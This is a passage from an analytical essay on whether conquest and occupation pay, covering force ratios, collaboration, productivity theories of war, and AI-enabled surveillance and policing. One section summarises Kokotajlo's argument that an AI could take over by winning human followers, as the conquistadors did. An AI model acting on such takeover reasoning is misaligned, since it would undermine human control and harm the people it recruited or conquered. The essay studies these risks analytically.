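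Jeffrey Friedman (2011) ran the broadest test, on about 170 insurgencies since the First World War. He too found that counterinsurgents succeeded more often when they had more troops per inhabitant in the contested area, but the effect was small. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants raised the chance of success by less than 15 per cent. He found no sign of a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000.

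All seven large studies in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) broadly agree that bigger forces have done better. They differ on how much size matters, and part of the disagreement is over who won. One check of 36 conflicts that appear in five data sets found that all five recorded the same outcome for only 11.

Governments also tend to send the most soldiers to the hardest wars, which makes soldiers look less useful than they are. Another likely reason for the weak results is that extra soldiers add little if they don't know whom to look for. The Dupuy Institute's study of 83 conflicts suggests that popular support for the insurgents matters a great deal. The number of soldiers per insurgent hardly affected the outcome when the insurgency had a narrow political base. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time they had five or fewer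 soldiers per insurgent, and won three-quarters of the time with ten or more. A conqueror facing a whole nation would probably be fighting a broadly popular insurgency.

### Devolved rule and resistance in France

If local officials make an occupation easier to maintain, an occupier should meet less resistance where it leaves them more authority. This is hard to test because occupiers tend to leave authority with people who were not going to resist anyway. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to avoid this problem by studying wartime France, where they thought chance had decided which areas kept more local authority.

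The armistice of 1940 divided France. German forces occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, and the Vichy government ran the south with no German garrison until November 1942. Ferwerda and Miller argue that the exact course of the demarcation line was arbitrary from one municipality to the next. If so, villages a few kilometres apart on opposite sides of the line should have been alike in wealth, politics and terrain, and differed mainly in who governed them. Using a regression discontinuity design, Ferwerda and Miller test for a jump in resistance at the line and attribute it to the difference in rule.

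They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attribute this to political co-optation, in which groups with a share in government have less reason to fight it. Violent resistance was higher in areas dominated by groups that the regime shut out, which under Vichy were mainly the parties of the left. This would mean that an occupier who governs through some local groups provokes resistance from some of those it excludes.

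Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, reply that the line was not arbitrary. They argue that the Germans wanted the main double-track railways on their side of it, because an army needs them to move troops and supplies. Resisters attacked railways for the same reason. More sabotage on the German side could therefore be due entirely to better targets rather than to who ran local government.

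The *Lines of Demarcation Appendix* (2016) separates municipalities with a double-track railway from those without one. Those with one saw roughly three times as much fighting on average. Within each group, the difference between the two zones was not statistically significant, either across all municipalities or within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line.

The objection is serious because the design depends on the two sides of the line being alike. The difference in government was also smaller than it looks on a map, since Vichy's laws and civil servants operated in the north too, under closer German supervision, and German troops had moved into the south before armed resistance became widespread. Co-optation may still have reduced resistance in France, but comparing the two sides of the demarcation line does not give a reliable estimate of how much.

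### Spanish conquerors and their allies

In the Spanish conquests in the Americas, local people did most of the fighting. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo studied these conquests as possible precedents for an AI takeover. He says he is not a historian, but the outline is well known. According to Kokotajlo (2020), Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so about 99% of his soldiers were locals. Smallpox had meanwhile killed many people on all sides.

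Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He captured the emperor, gave orders through him for months, killed him and then ruled through puppets. A conqueror who rules through a local figurehead gives that figurehead a following he can later use against the conqueror. One of Pizarro's puppets, Manco Inca, escaped and raised a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. Spain did not complete its control until 1572.

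Kokotajlo generalizes from these cases in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He argues that military takeover is largely a matter of persuading people to obey, and that each victory wins allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody at once. Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards, but he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have taken Mexico. He thinks an AI could also take over by winning human followers, without dramatic new weapons.

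According to the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, the Spaniards did not at first speak the local languages, so after the conquest they governed through native nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The people of Tlaxcala, who had fought beside Cortés, were treated better than others. One participant suspected that such loose control, with occasional rebellions, would cost about as much as it brought in. Another answered that the Spanish crown spent very little on its American possessions and received enough from them to cause inflation in Europe.

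This kind of conquest requires a divided society and allies who don't foresee what will happen to them. The Spaniards broke their treaties with Cortés's allies once they no longer needed the help. In a world of several strong powers, potential allies would probably know this history, but they might still join the winning side for fear of being conquered next.

### How occupations end

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) judges 7 of 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars mostly successful, 4 mixed and 13 mostly failures. He defines an occupation as temporary control by a state that intends to leave. He judges success by whether the occupier secured its long-term interests and whether that justified the money spent, the lives lost, the opportunities missed and any new rivalry with another power.

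He thinks most occupiers face a dilemma. They need years to achieve anything, but the longer they stay, the more the population resents them and the more their own citizens want to leave. They can go home early and risk having to return, or stay and take on a burden they cannot justify. Three conditions make it easier to stay: the population wants help with rebuilding, both sides fear the same enemy, and the occupier can credibly promise to leave.

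Japan after 1945 met all three conditions. Its cities were in ruins and it feared the Soviet Union. The Americans kept the emperor, which reduced opposition, and Japan had enough skill and industry to pay much of the cost of the occupation, twice as much as it received in American aid. The initial force of 450,000 was only about 6 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. Korea, which the Americans also occupied in 1945, had suffered far less war damage and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule. The Americans mostly failed to win its people over. Across the whole sample, occupations failed in 11 of the 13 cases where the population did not need help and succeeded in 5 of the 7 where it wanted help.

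Six of the seven successes began around the end of the Second World War, and most of those had the same occupier and the same feared enemy, so they are not really independent cases. The seventh was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. Edelstein himself judged which occupations succeeded, though he believes that changing a few doubtful judgments would not change the pattern.

Conquest differs from the occupations he counted because a conqueror means to keep control. His sample leaves out colonies, annexations and wartime occupations such as Germany's in France, so the 13 failures don't show that most conquests fail. Some colonial empires lasted for centuries. The failures do suggest that a conqueror is at a disadvantage because it cannot promise to leave, which is one of the best ways to reduce resistance. But it also has advantages over a temporary occupier. Its officials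 can learn the language and build careers in the country, and informers need not worry that the conqueror will be gone in two years.

### The theory that all rule rests on cooperation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that every government faces a version of the occupier's problem. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he wondered why the many let the few govern them so easily. He reasoned that the governed are always stronger because there are more of them, and concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them, meaning people's beliefs that a government is useful to them, has a right to rule and protects their property.

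Hume wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like cattle, but still had to lead his own guards by their opinion. A conqueror's guards do not have to come from the conquered people, and a foreign army can be loyal to its own government while it terrorises another country. Hume's argument therefore shows that a conqueror needs willing soldiers, but not that the conquered have to be willing too.

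In *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972), the historian Ronald Robinson argued that European empires depended on collaborators as much as on anything Europeans did. A few thousand officials could not collect taxes, move goods or keep order among millions without local chiefs, merchants, clerks and soldiers. These people cooperated in return for offices, trade or protection against rivals. These bargains needed constant upkeep, because a collaborator who gave the Europeans too much lost his standing at home and with it his usefulness. Robinson thought colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of collaborators.

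Robinson's theory explains why small garrisons could rule large countries and why their control could collapse quickly. It explains brutal conquests less well, because people there worked to avoid prison or death, which is not consent in any ordinary sense. As with Liberman's machinist, each person can have little power over the occupier even though the occupier depends on them collectively.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt set out the consent theory in *On Violence* (1970). She held that power comes from people acting together, while violence relies on weapons and other tools. No government, she argued, has ever rested on violence alone. Even a dictator who rules by torture needs secret police and informers, and slave-owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, relied on solidarity among themselves. Once soldiers and police stop obeying, a ruler's weapons are useless to him. She thought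 only robot soldiers could change this, because they would remove the need for human helpers and might let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button.

Arendt's exception fills the gap Hume left, since robot guards would have no opinions to win over. They would free a ruler from depending on his own army before they freed him from depending on the people he had conquered. Her exception also concerns destroying people, which is different from governing or profiting from them. In her theory, violence can destroy power but never create it. A robot army could shoot strikers, but that would not enable it to find the farmer who had hidden his grain, keep the tax rolls or mine coal. A conqueror would still need the conquered for those tasks unless other machines could do them.

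## Why rich states stopped profiting from conquest

Some kinds of wealth can already be produced with very few local people. The Saudi state oil company has roughly 75,000 employees in a country of about 35 million and pumps around a tenth of the world's crude oil. A conqueror of the Persian Gulf's oil fields would not have to tax local businesses or get resentful engineers to invent things, and could hire foreigners to run the wells, as the Gulf states do. Brooks's arguments about knowledge workers and scattered supply chains hardly apply there. Yet the United States, which for decades has had the forces to defeat any army in the region, has never annexed an oil field there.

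In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) argue that existing theories cannot explain why powerful countries leave easily extracted wealth alone. They propose that a rich country's labour and capital earn too much at home to be worth diverting into conquest.

### The two effects of productivity

The opportunity cost of a war rises as the civilian economy becomes more productive. A country loses a little grain when it sends a subsistence farmer to the front, but much more valuable output when it sends a skilled machinist. A government with a volunteer army has to compete with civilian wages, so this cost appears in its budget. A government that conscripts spends less, but the country loses the same output.

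Productive countries also tend to fight better. Radios, armoured vehicles and guided bombs let a small force do what once took a large one. In other words, these countries have more military prowess, which is how much military power a given amount of labour and capital yields. More prowess means that a conquest needs fewer soldiers and less equipment. Put together:

cost of conquest = assets needed × civilian output lost per asset

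Suppose a conquest worth 1,200 needs 100 units of soldiers and equipment, each of which would have produced 10 in civilian work. The conquest costs 1,000 in lost civilian output and leaves a profit of 200. If civilian productivity triples while military prowess only doubles, the state needs 50 units, but each would have produced 30 at home, so the conquest costs 1,500 and loses 300. If prowess had quadrupled instead, the state would have needed only 25 units, at a cost of 750, and its profit would have grown to 450.

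Wealth can make conquest more or less profitable, depending on what a society's inventors work on. Better tractors raise the value of labour at home but do little for the army, while better missiles mainly help the army. Coe and Markowitz document that investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian uses since at least 1950, and infer that rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable.

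The civilian lead was once smaller. The Congressional Research Service estimates that American military research made up over a third of the world's research spending in 1960, and that its share has since fallen to a few per cent. Governments could choose to reverse that trend.

In early modern Europe, prowess grew faster than civilian productivity. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest* (2006), argues that western European rulers competed in a long military tournament that encouraged innovation in weapons and tactics. He supports this with price data from England, France and Germany and with physical measures of military productivity. Farm and craft work improved slowly over the same centuries, so European soldiers became much more effective at fighting without becoming much more productive in civilian work. On Coe and Markowitz's theory, conquest should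 be most profitable under these conditions.

Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner proposed a related theory in 2011 to explain why empires rose and fell. In their account, some states expand after a technological shock gives them a military advantage. Rising labour costs and changes in military technology then erode that advantage, while economic development reduces the payoff from seizing land, minerals and capital. Coe and Markowitz put more weight on the conqueror's costs, so they test their theory on a prize that has kept its value.

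### What the Persian Gulf would have cost

The test compares two potential conquerors of the Gulf's oil and gas reserves: the United States in 2003, which was very productive, and Iraq in 1990, which was not. The amounts are in billions of 2007 dollars a year.

| | United States, 2003 | Iraq, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 82 | 159 |
| Cost | at least 198 | at most 123 |
| Result | loss of at least 116 | profit of at least 36 |

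Nobody can know exactly what these wars would have cost, so Coe and Markowitz estimate bounds from studies of comparable wars. For the United States they need only a lower bound, since any cost they missed would make the loss bigger. For Iraq they need an upper bound, because they claim that conquest would have been profitable even if it had been very expensive.

Estimates of war costs vary so much that it makes sense to use bounds. Among the works Coe and Markowitz cite, the Congressional Research Service counted about 815 billion dollars of American spending on the Iraq War by 2014, while Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes's *The Three Trillion Dollar War* also included long-term and indirect costs. They also cite Kamran Mofid's study of Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which put Iraq's total losses at about 450 billion dollars. That was roughly 100 billion a year in 2007 prices, about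 equal to Iraq's annual output. The ceiling of 123 billion is higher than that yearly loss, so it allows for a war as ruinous as that one.

Public data give a rough idea of the size of the two effects. Iraq had about a million soldiers in 1990, between six and seven times the roughly 150,000 troops the United States used to occupy Iraq. American output per person in 2003 was perhaps seven or eight times Iraq's in the late 1980s, though Iraq's official exchange rate makes its output hard to measure. If soldiers were the only cost, the American force would have cost only slightly more than the Iraqi one. But an American soldier also uses far more equipment, fuel and medical care, which helps explain why the lower bound on the American cost is 1.6 times the upper bound on the Iraqi cost.

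### Weak points in the comparison

Neither conquest took place, and two cases are not enough to separate the effect of productivity from that of the countries' other differences. Iraq shares a border with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, while the United States would have to ship its army across an ocean even if Americans were poor. Saddam Hussein was also willing to lose far more soldiers than any American president would have accepted.

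The American war in Iraq in 2003 is an imperfect guide to a war for oil, because the United States was trying to set up a new government for the whole country. A conqueror interested only in oil might guard the fields and ports and ignore the cities, which could take fewer troops. But oil installations are easy to damage, and Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 wells as they left Kuwait in 1991.

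A larger difficulty is that the benefits differ almost as much as the costs. Iraq's net result is at least 152 billion dollars a year better than America's, and 77 billion of that comes from a larger benefit. Iraq would have lost 41 billion a year if it had gained only the American 82 billion and its costs were at their upper limit. The United States would still have lost at least 39 billion a year with Iraq's benefit of 159 billion. The American loss is therefore fairly robust, but the Iraqi profit depends heavily on what the oil was worth to Iraq.

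The price of oil matters for the same reason. Adjusted for inflation, crude cost more than two and a half times as much in 2008 as in 2003. If the American benefit had risen in proportion, it would have passed 200 billion dollars and slightly exceeded the cost floor. Yet the United States did not try to annex the Gulf that year. Perhaps the true cost was well above the floor, the price spike looked temporary, or Americans had reasons for restraint that had little to do with profit.

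Iraq tried a smaller version of the conquest when it annexed Kuwait in August 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. In the sum set out earlier, P, the loss from punishment, far exceeded V, whatever V might have been. Conquest may pay best for poor states with large armies, but richer states can stop them from keeping what they take.

So the figures are good evidence that the United States would have lost money on Gulf oil, but weaker evidence that American productivity was the reason.

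### Rich states may also want less land

Conquest may have declined partly because fewer states depended on rents from land, so fewer had an economic reason to fight for it. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, measured how much states had depended on these rents over 200 years. In their 160 regression models, states that depended more on them were reliably more likely to compete militarily for territory, whether they were democracies or autocracies.

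Rich states still use force abroad. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013) examined military disputes from 1870 to 2000 and found that states project power more often and over greater distances as doing so becomes cheaper or as they grow wealthier. But their aims seem to change. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon 2019) argues that states that earn less from land care less about controlling territory and more about reaching distant markets. For example, an American fleet that keeps the Gulf open to tankers secures a supply of oil that the United States does not own.

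The two explanations are hard to tell apart historically, because the countries with expensive labour have mostly been those that do not depend on land for their income. AI could separate them if automation moved income from labour to land and minerals, because a rich state could then come to depend on land again. The research on land rents would predict more competition for territory in that case, even if war still cost too much to be profitable. Under Coe and Markowitz's theory, the state's cost of fighting would also matter.

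### A break-even condition for AI

The American figures offer a simple way to see how much would have to change. What follows is an illustration built on those figures, and Coe and Markowitz did not make this calculation themselves. Let civilian productivity rise by a factor *g*, military prowess by a factor *m* and the value of the prize by a factor *b*. The benefit becomes 82 × b. Each asset costs *g* times as much to divert from civilian work, but the conquest needs only 1/*m* as many of them, so the cost becomes 198 × g/m. The conquest breaks even when the two are equal:

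m × b / g = 198 / 82 ≈ 2.4

Below 2.4 the United States loses money, and above it the conquest starts to pay. Three invented sets of values show how differently this can turn out:

| | g | m | b | m × b / g | Benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian boom | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 123 | 495 | −372 |
| Equal progress, dearer prize | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 164 | 198 | −34 |
| Military lead | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 123 | 99 | +24 |

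In the civilian boom, conquest becomes a much worse investment than it was in 2003, even though the army becomes twice as effective. If military prowess and civilian productivity grow equally, the cost of conquest doesn't change, and conquest can become profitable only if the prize becomes more valuable. Conquest pays in the last row because military prowess grows twice as fast as civilian productivity.

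The threshold is a lower bound because 198 is itself a lower bound. Iraq's figures give a threshold of 123/159, or about 0.8, so a conqueror like Iraq could still profit if civilian productivity rose somewhat faster than *m* and *b* together.

The factor *m* must also measure prowess relative to a particular victim. If the victim buys the same drones and software, the conqueror may need more assets than before. Suppose the victim's progress cancels half of the conqueror's gain in the military-lead case. Then *m* falls from 4 to 2, the cost rises to 198, and a profit of 24 becomes a loss of 75. If two states have comparable AI, *m* could stay close to 1 even when both make large technological gains.

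The calculation also assumes that prowess can reduce every cost. A better army does not reduce the cost of sanctions or lost trade, and a richer economy may have more trade to lose.

### Who is investing in AI, and for what

Coe and Markowitz predicted that AI would make conquest less profitable if investment in AI stayed mainly civilian. In dollar terms, that investment has stayed mainly civilian. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over 210 billion dollars on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on the year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The four companies expect to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year, which *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang 2026) puts at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. With a fifth company included, the total could reach 828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall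 Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

The nearest military figure is the 53.6 billion dollars that the Pentagon asked Congress for in the 2027 fiscal year to fund autonomy, drone platforms and logistics under attack, out of a total request of 1.5 trillion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) also includes defences against drones, which brings the figure to 75 billion. The four companies' investment is about thirteen times the 53.6 billion and about ten times the 75 billion.

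Military spending on autonomy appears to be growing much faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which handles most of the money, had only 225.9 million dollars the year before, so the request would multiply its budget more than 200 times. Some of that increase is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the 53.6 billion combines all the department's unmanned efforts, including maintenance and training. Other offices were presumably already paying for some of these.

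The comparison is also rough on the civilian side, because the companies are mostly paying for buildings and chips rather than research, and not all of that spending is for AI. Neither total covers China, and the Pentagon's drone request leaves out any spending on AI for intelligence or planning.

Even with perfect figures, it would be unclear whether to compare totals or shares. The prediction depends on *g* and *m*, which are rates of improvement, and the civilian economy is much larger than the military. The four companies' investment equals a little over 2 per cent of American output, while the drone request is about 3.6 per cent of the military budget, so by share the military is investing at least as heavily. Totals matter more for research, because a better algorithm costs the same to invent however many machines use it, but shares matter more for equipment, because an army has to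 buy a machine for every task it wants to automate. AI needs both research and equipment, so the thirteen-to-one ratio supports Coe and Markowitz's prediction less strongly than it first appears.

Civilian AI can also make armies better. A model that a company trained to manage warehouses might manage an invasion's supplies, even though the military never paid for the training. This weakens any forecast based on who pays for research, but it does not by itself make conquest profitable. Even if every civilian improvement carried over to the army in full, the ratio *m/g* would stay at 1. The ratio would rise above 1 only if AI helped with invading and policing more than with ordinary work. This is possible because an occupation takes many people, as the force ratios show, and much of their work is routine.

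### When the soldier is a machine

A more serious objection is that rising productivity makes soldiers more expensive but need not do the same for machines. Human workers are in limited supply, so when a country becomes more productive, employers compete for the same people and wages rise. An occupying soldier then becomes more expensive even if he does the same work as before. Machines are different because factories can make more of them. If a patrol robot costs 20,000 dollars to build, a government that sends one abroad can replace it at home for that amount, so this is the opportunity cost, however much the robot would have earned in civilian work. The formula for such machines should therefore omit *g*, and better factories might even bring the price down.

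The Pentagon is already trying to mass-produce such machines. Its new autonomy office absorbed an earlier programme, Replicator, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as an effort to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose. These drones are built to fight another army and cannot govern a town, but they suggest that a large military now wants to build its strength from mass-produced weapons bought by the thousand.

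The objection works only if factories can keep up with demand, and right now they can't always do so. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by 5 billion dollars because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. During a shortage, a conqueror that uses a data centre to run an occupation gives up what customers would have paid for it. Coe and Markowitz's argument then applies to computers as well as machinists. As production catches up, the cost of using a machine should fall towards the cost of building it. But inputs such as electricity, metals and sites for power stations might stay scarce for much longer, and growing demand could make them more expensive.

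Most conquests would probably use a mixture of people and machines for some time. To allow for this, let *s* be the share of the original cost that still depends on people or other scarce inputs, and let machines do the rest at *k* times its original cost. The yearly cost is then

198 × [s × g + (1 − s) × k] / m

Suppose civilian productivity triples, machines do their share of the work at half the original cost, prowess doubles and the prize is still worth 82. If half of the original cost still depends on people, conquest costs 173 a year and loses 91, because the people who remain have become so expensive. If only a tenth does, conquest costs 74 and makes a profit of 8.

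This argument assumes that people still earn more as the economy grows. If machines took over most civilian jobs, wages could fall and a government could recruit soldiers very cheaply, because people would have few other jobs to choose from. A country with idle workers and automated factories would then give up little civilian output by sending an army of people or machines abroad.

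## What automated policing could replace in an occupation

Replacing soldiers with cheap machines would matter most after an invasion, because an occupation needs so many people for so long. In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of lecture slides, Gartzke extends his idea that occupation could revive, suggesting that a "second colonial era" may follow. In his model, a state can make, buy or take what it wants. Rich states mostly buy, because taking has required expensive garrisons. If machines make garrisons cheap, some places become cheaper to take than to trade with, especially those that cannot defend themselves against military robots. He expects the motive to be strategic more often than economic. An occupier of a country like Iraq could also be more patient, since staying would cost it little.

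Gartzke also suggests that resisters might attack the occupier's own civilians, leaders and allies, because destroying a patrol robot hardly hurts an owner who can send another. Protecting those people would add to the cost of the occupation, even though the money would be spent at home.

Suppression includes identifying people, tracking their movements, finding out who resists, patrolling, making arrests and punishing. Machines are much better at some of these tasks than at others, but his argument treats suppression as a single job that they can take over.

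### Identifying and tracking people

Machines already identify and track people well. Once an occupier has cameras and a database of faces, checking one more face takes almost no extra work, and mobile phones reveal their owners' movements. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes how Israel checks Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. A camera photographs each person, software called Red Wolf compares the face with a database, and a colour on a screen shows the soldier whether to let the person through. Soldiers took many of the photographs in the database with a phone app. In 2021 the Washington Post reported that their units competed for prizes for taking the most.

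These tools have not visibly reduced the number of soldiers Israel needs. After a wave of attacks in 2022, it raised its force in the West Bank from about 13 battalions to about 25. In early 2025 the United Nations counted 849 checkpoints, gates and other obstacles to movement there. Israel also relies on the Palestinian Authority, which has about 30,000 security personnel. Israel might have needed still more soldiers without the cameras, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

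Face recognition only works if the occupier has a register that connects faces to names. The occupier may capture one, as Germany did in Paris, but the defender can now move it out of reach. A week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that it could store government data abroad, and then copied its main registers to Amazon's servers.

Russia captured some local records but had to collect much of its information person by person. Its officials photographed and fingerprinted civilians, questioned them and searched their phones, a process they call filtration. In 2022, researchers at Yale identified 21 sites used for filtration in the Donetsk region alone. Russia then required Russian papers for pensions, medical care and eventually the right to stay. By March 2025 it said it had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions it claims to have annexed. Registering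 a population this way takes many clerks and guards, but mostly at the start.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI succeeds where institutions supply plentiful data, repeated practice and stable rules, all of which war tends to destroy. An occupation falls between commerce and war. Its checkpoints repeat the same task thousands of times a day, which suits AI, but the conqueror may first have to rebuild the institutions its invasion wrecked.

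American forces tried large-scale identification in two occupations. By 2011 they held fingerprints, iris scans or photographs of about 2.2 million Iraqis and 1.1 million Afghans, according to the New York Times. When nearly 500 prisoners escaped through a tunnel in Kandahar that spring, routine checks caught about 35 of them within days. The Taliban still won the war ten years later and captured some of the scanners. Soldiers could use the database to recognise a known fugitive but not to predict who would join the Taliban next.

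### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence that such systems reduce unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software. They found about 28,000 contracts between these firms and public security agencies, and compared them with reports of protests, public demands and threats in each prefecture, a level of government below the province.

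Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less facial recognition software would be misleading, because police buy more of it where there is more unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest in each prefecture from thunder, rain and poor visibility, which affect whether people go out to protest but are outside police control. They then tested whether the predicted unrest occurred less often where the police already owned more of the software.

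A one-standard-deviation increase in the software cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and by at least half when police had also bought more cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the result is not just a sign of richer or more modern local government. The evidence is weaker for the software alone than for the software and cameras together, since two of the four versions of the software-only test narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

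The study also found that a year after police bought the software, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the clearest evidence so far that AI can replace police labour. The desk officers analysed the software's output. The data end in 2019, before language models could do much of that work, so a police force that bought the same tools today might need fewer analysts too.

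An occupier could not count on the same results, because China's police already had identity records for nearly everyone, spoke the language and did not expect to leave. Facial recognition deters protesters by making it likely that the police will visit them afterwards, so it still requires police who can make those visits. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

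### Learning who resists

Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, is closer to an occupation. From 2016 the government combined checkpoints, cameras and phone searches with a police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with the platform, and reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that the app listed 36 types of people to investigate. Police could visit people for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention.

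The surveillance in Xinjiang took a great deal of human work. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 advertisements for security jobs there in the year from August 2016. That is about 4 new posts for every 1,000 of the region's roughly 24 million people, on top of the police and troops already there. Many recruits were Uyghurs. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families and report on them. Flagging suspects by computer added to the work, because people had to question, arrest and guard those suspects.

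Zenz put Xinjiang's spending on domestic security in 2017 at 58 billion yuan, nearly double the year before and about 5 per cent of the region's output. That excludes the cost of some central government forces and the output lost by detaining people. A conqueror that could extract a third of output, as Germany did in France, could easily afford this, but Xinjiang doesn't bring in that much, and Beijing pays for more than half of the regional government's spending.

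Chinese officials credit their policy with ending terrorist attacks. By most outside estimates, they also detained at least a million people, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) provides the main evidence that machines can make an occupier worse informed. Lyall and Wilson studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that great powers won 81 per cent of those before the First World War but only 40 per cent afterward. They attribute much of the decline to motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies bought or seized their food locally, so they dealt with villagers every day and learned who they were. A modern army gets its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels by vehicle, so it has little contact with villagers.

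In wars since 1918, the most mechanised armies had an estimated chance of victory about half that of the least mechanised, though the plausible reduction ranges from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, governments that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while those without them won 41 of 103. Governments may have sent helicopters to the hardest wars, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. Being a foreign occupier was also associated with a 59 per cent lower chance of winning.

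To see why vehicles might matter, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne had about 68 soldiers for each vehicle, and the 4th Infantry had 10. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The task force that included the 4th Infantry had 35,000 soldiers but averaged only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Tips to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 a week the following January. The 101st arrested 11 people a day, and the 4th Infantry arrested 33. Many of those arrested by the 4th Infantry were innocent, because its soldiers often could not tell who was an insurgent.

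The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 4th Infantry, whose area included Saddam Hussein's home region. Wilson had been the 101st's chief of plans, and many of the records came from that division. The 101st's success was also short-lived. A much smaller force replaced it in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the main city in its area. This fits the theory, since the information depended on soldiers who had gone home.

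### Whether AI would restore the information

Robots could avoid one problem of mechanisation, which is that vehicles tie up soldiers. A tank takes four soldiers to operate, and an uncrewed vehicle could free them to walk the streets. But an occupier that used robots to keep its soldiers at home would have even less contact with the population than the 4th Infantry did.

AI could gather some of the information that the foot patrols did. Lyall and Wilson found that governments did worse where the population spoke more languages, and machine translation makes language much less of an obstacle. Phones can also help. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where new towers extended mobile coverage. They suggest that the coverage made it easier to eavesdrop on insurgents and safer for civilians to inform on them.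 The Taliban apparently agreed, since they forced Afghan phone companies to switch off towers at night.

Resisters can stop using the devices that give them away. Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, its planners kept the details off phones that Israel could monitor, and Israeli intelligence misjudged the warnings it did have. Total surveillance might make it harder for people to organise in large numbers, but a small group that meets in person leaves much less data for a computer to analyse.

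Screening a large population also produces many false alarms. Suppose 30,000 of an occupied country's 30 million people belong to the resistance, and a program correctly flags 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. Its list would contain about 28,500 resisters and 300,000 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those on it would be innocent. Arresting them all would be the kind of indiscriminate punishment that Kalyvas thinks creates guerrillas. At ten hours a case, about 1,900 full-time investigators could check the whole list in a year. A sizeable occupation force could spare them, but they might have to get much of their information from the suspects' neighbours.

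Israel's experience suggests that surveillance often helps an occupier recruit informers rather than replace them. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, refused to take further part in actions against Palestinians. They said the unit collected private details about Palestinians, such as health problems and sexual orientation, that Israel could use to pressure them into informing. Russia has made similar use of local people. According to a 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Russian planners assumed that about 8 per cent of an occupied population had to collaborate, willingly or under duress. That is 80 people per 1,000, four times the ratio planners often use for the whole occupying force, though most would do far less than a soldier's work.

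Automation might increase voluntary tips if it made an occupation cheap enough to continue for decades, because informers would have less reason to fear that the occupier would abandon them. The prospect of such a long occupation could also harden resistance among others, who could no longer wait for the occupier to leave.

### Patrolling and holding ground

Ukraine has used ground robots more than any other country. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, its robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, so it has reason to publish impressive totals. If the total is accurate, robots carried out about 800 missions a day, which would make them ordinary equipment.

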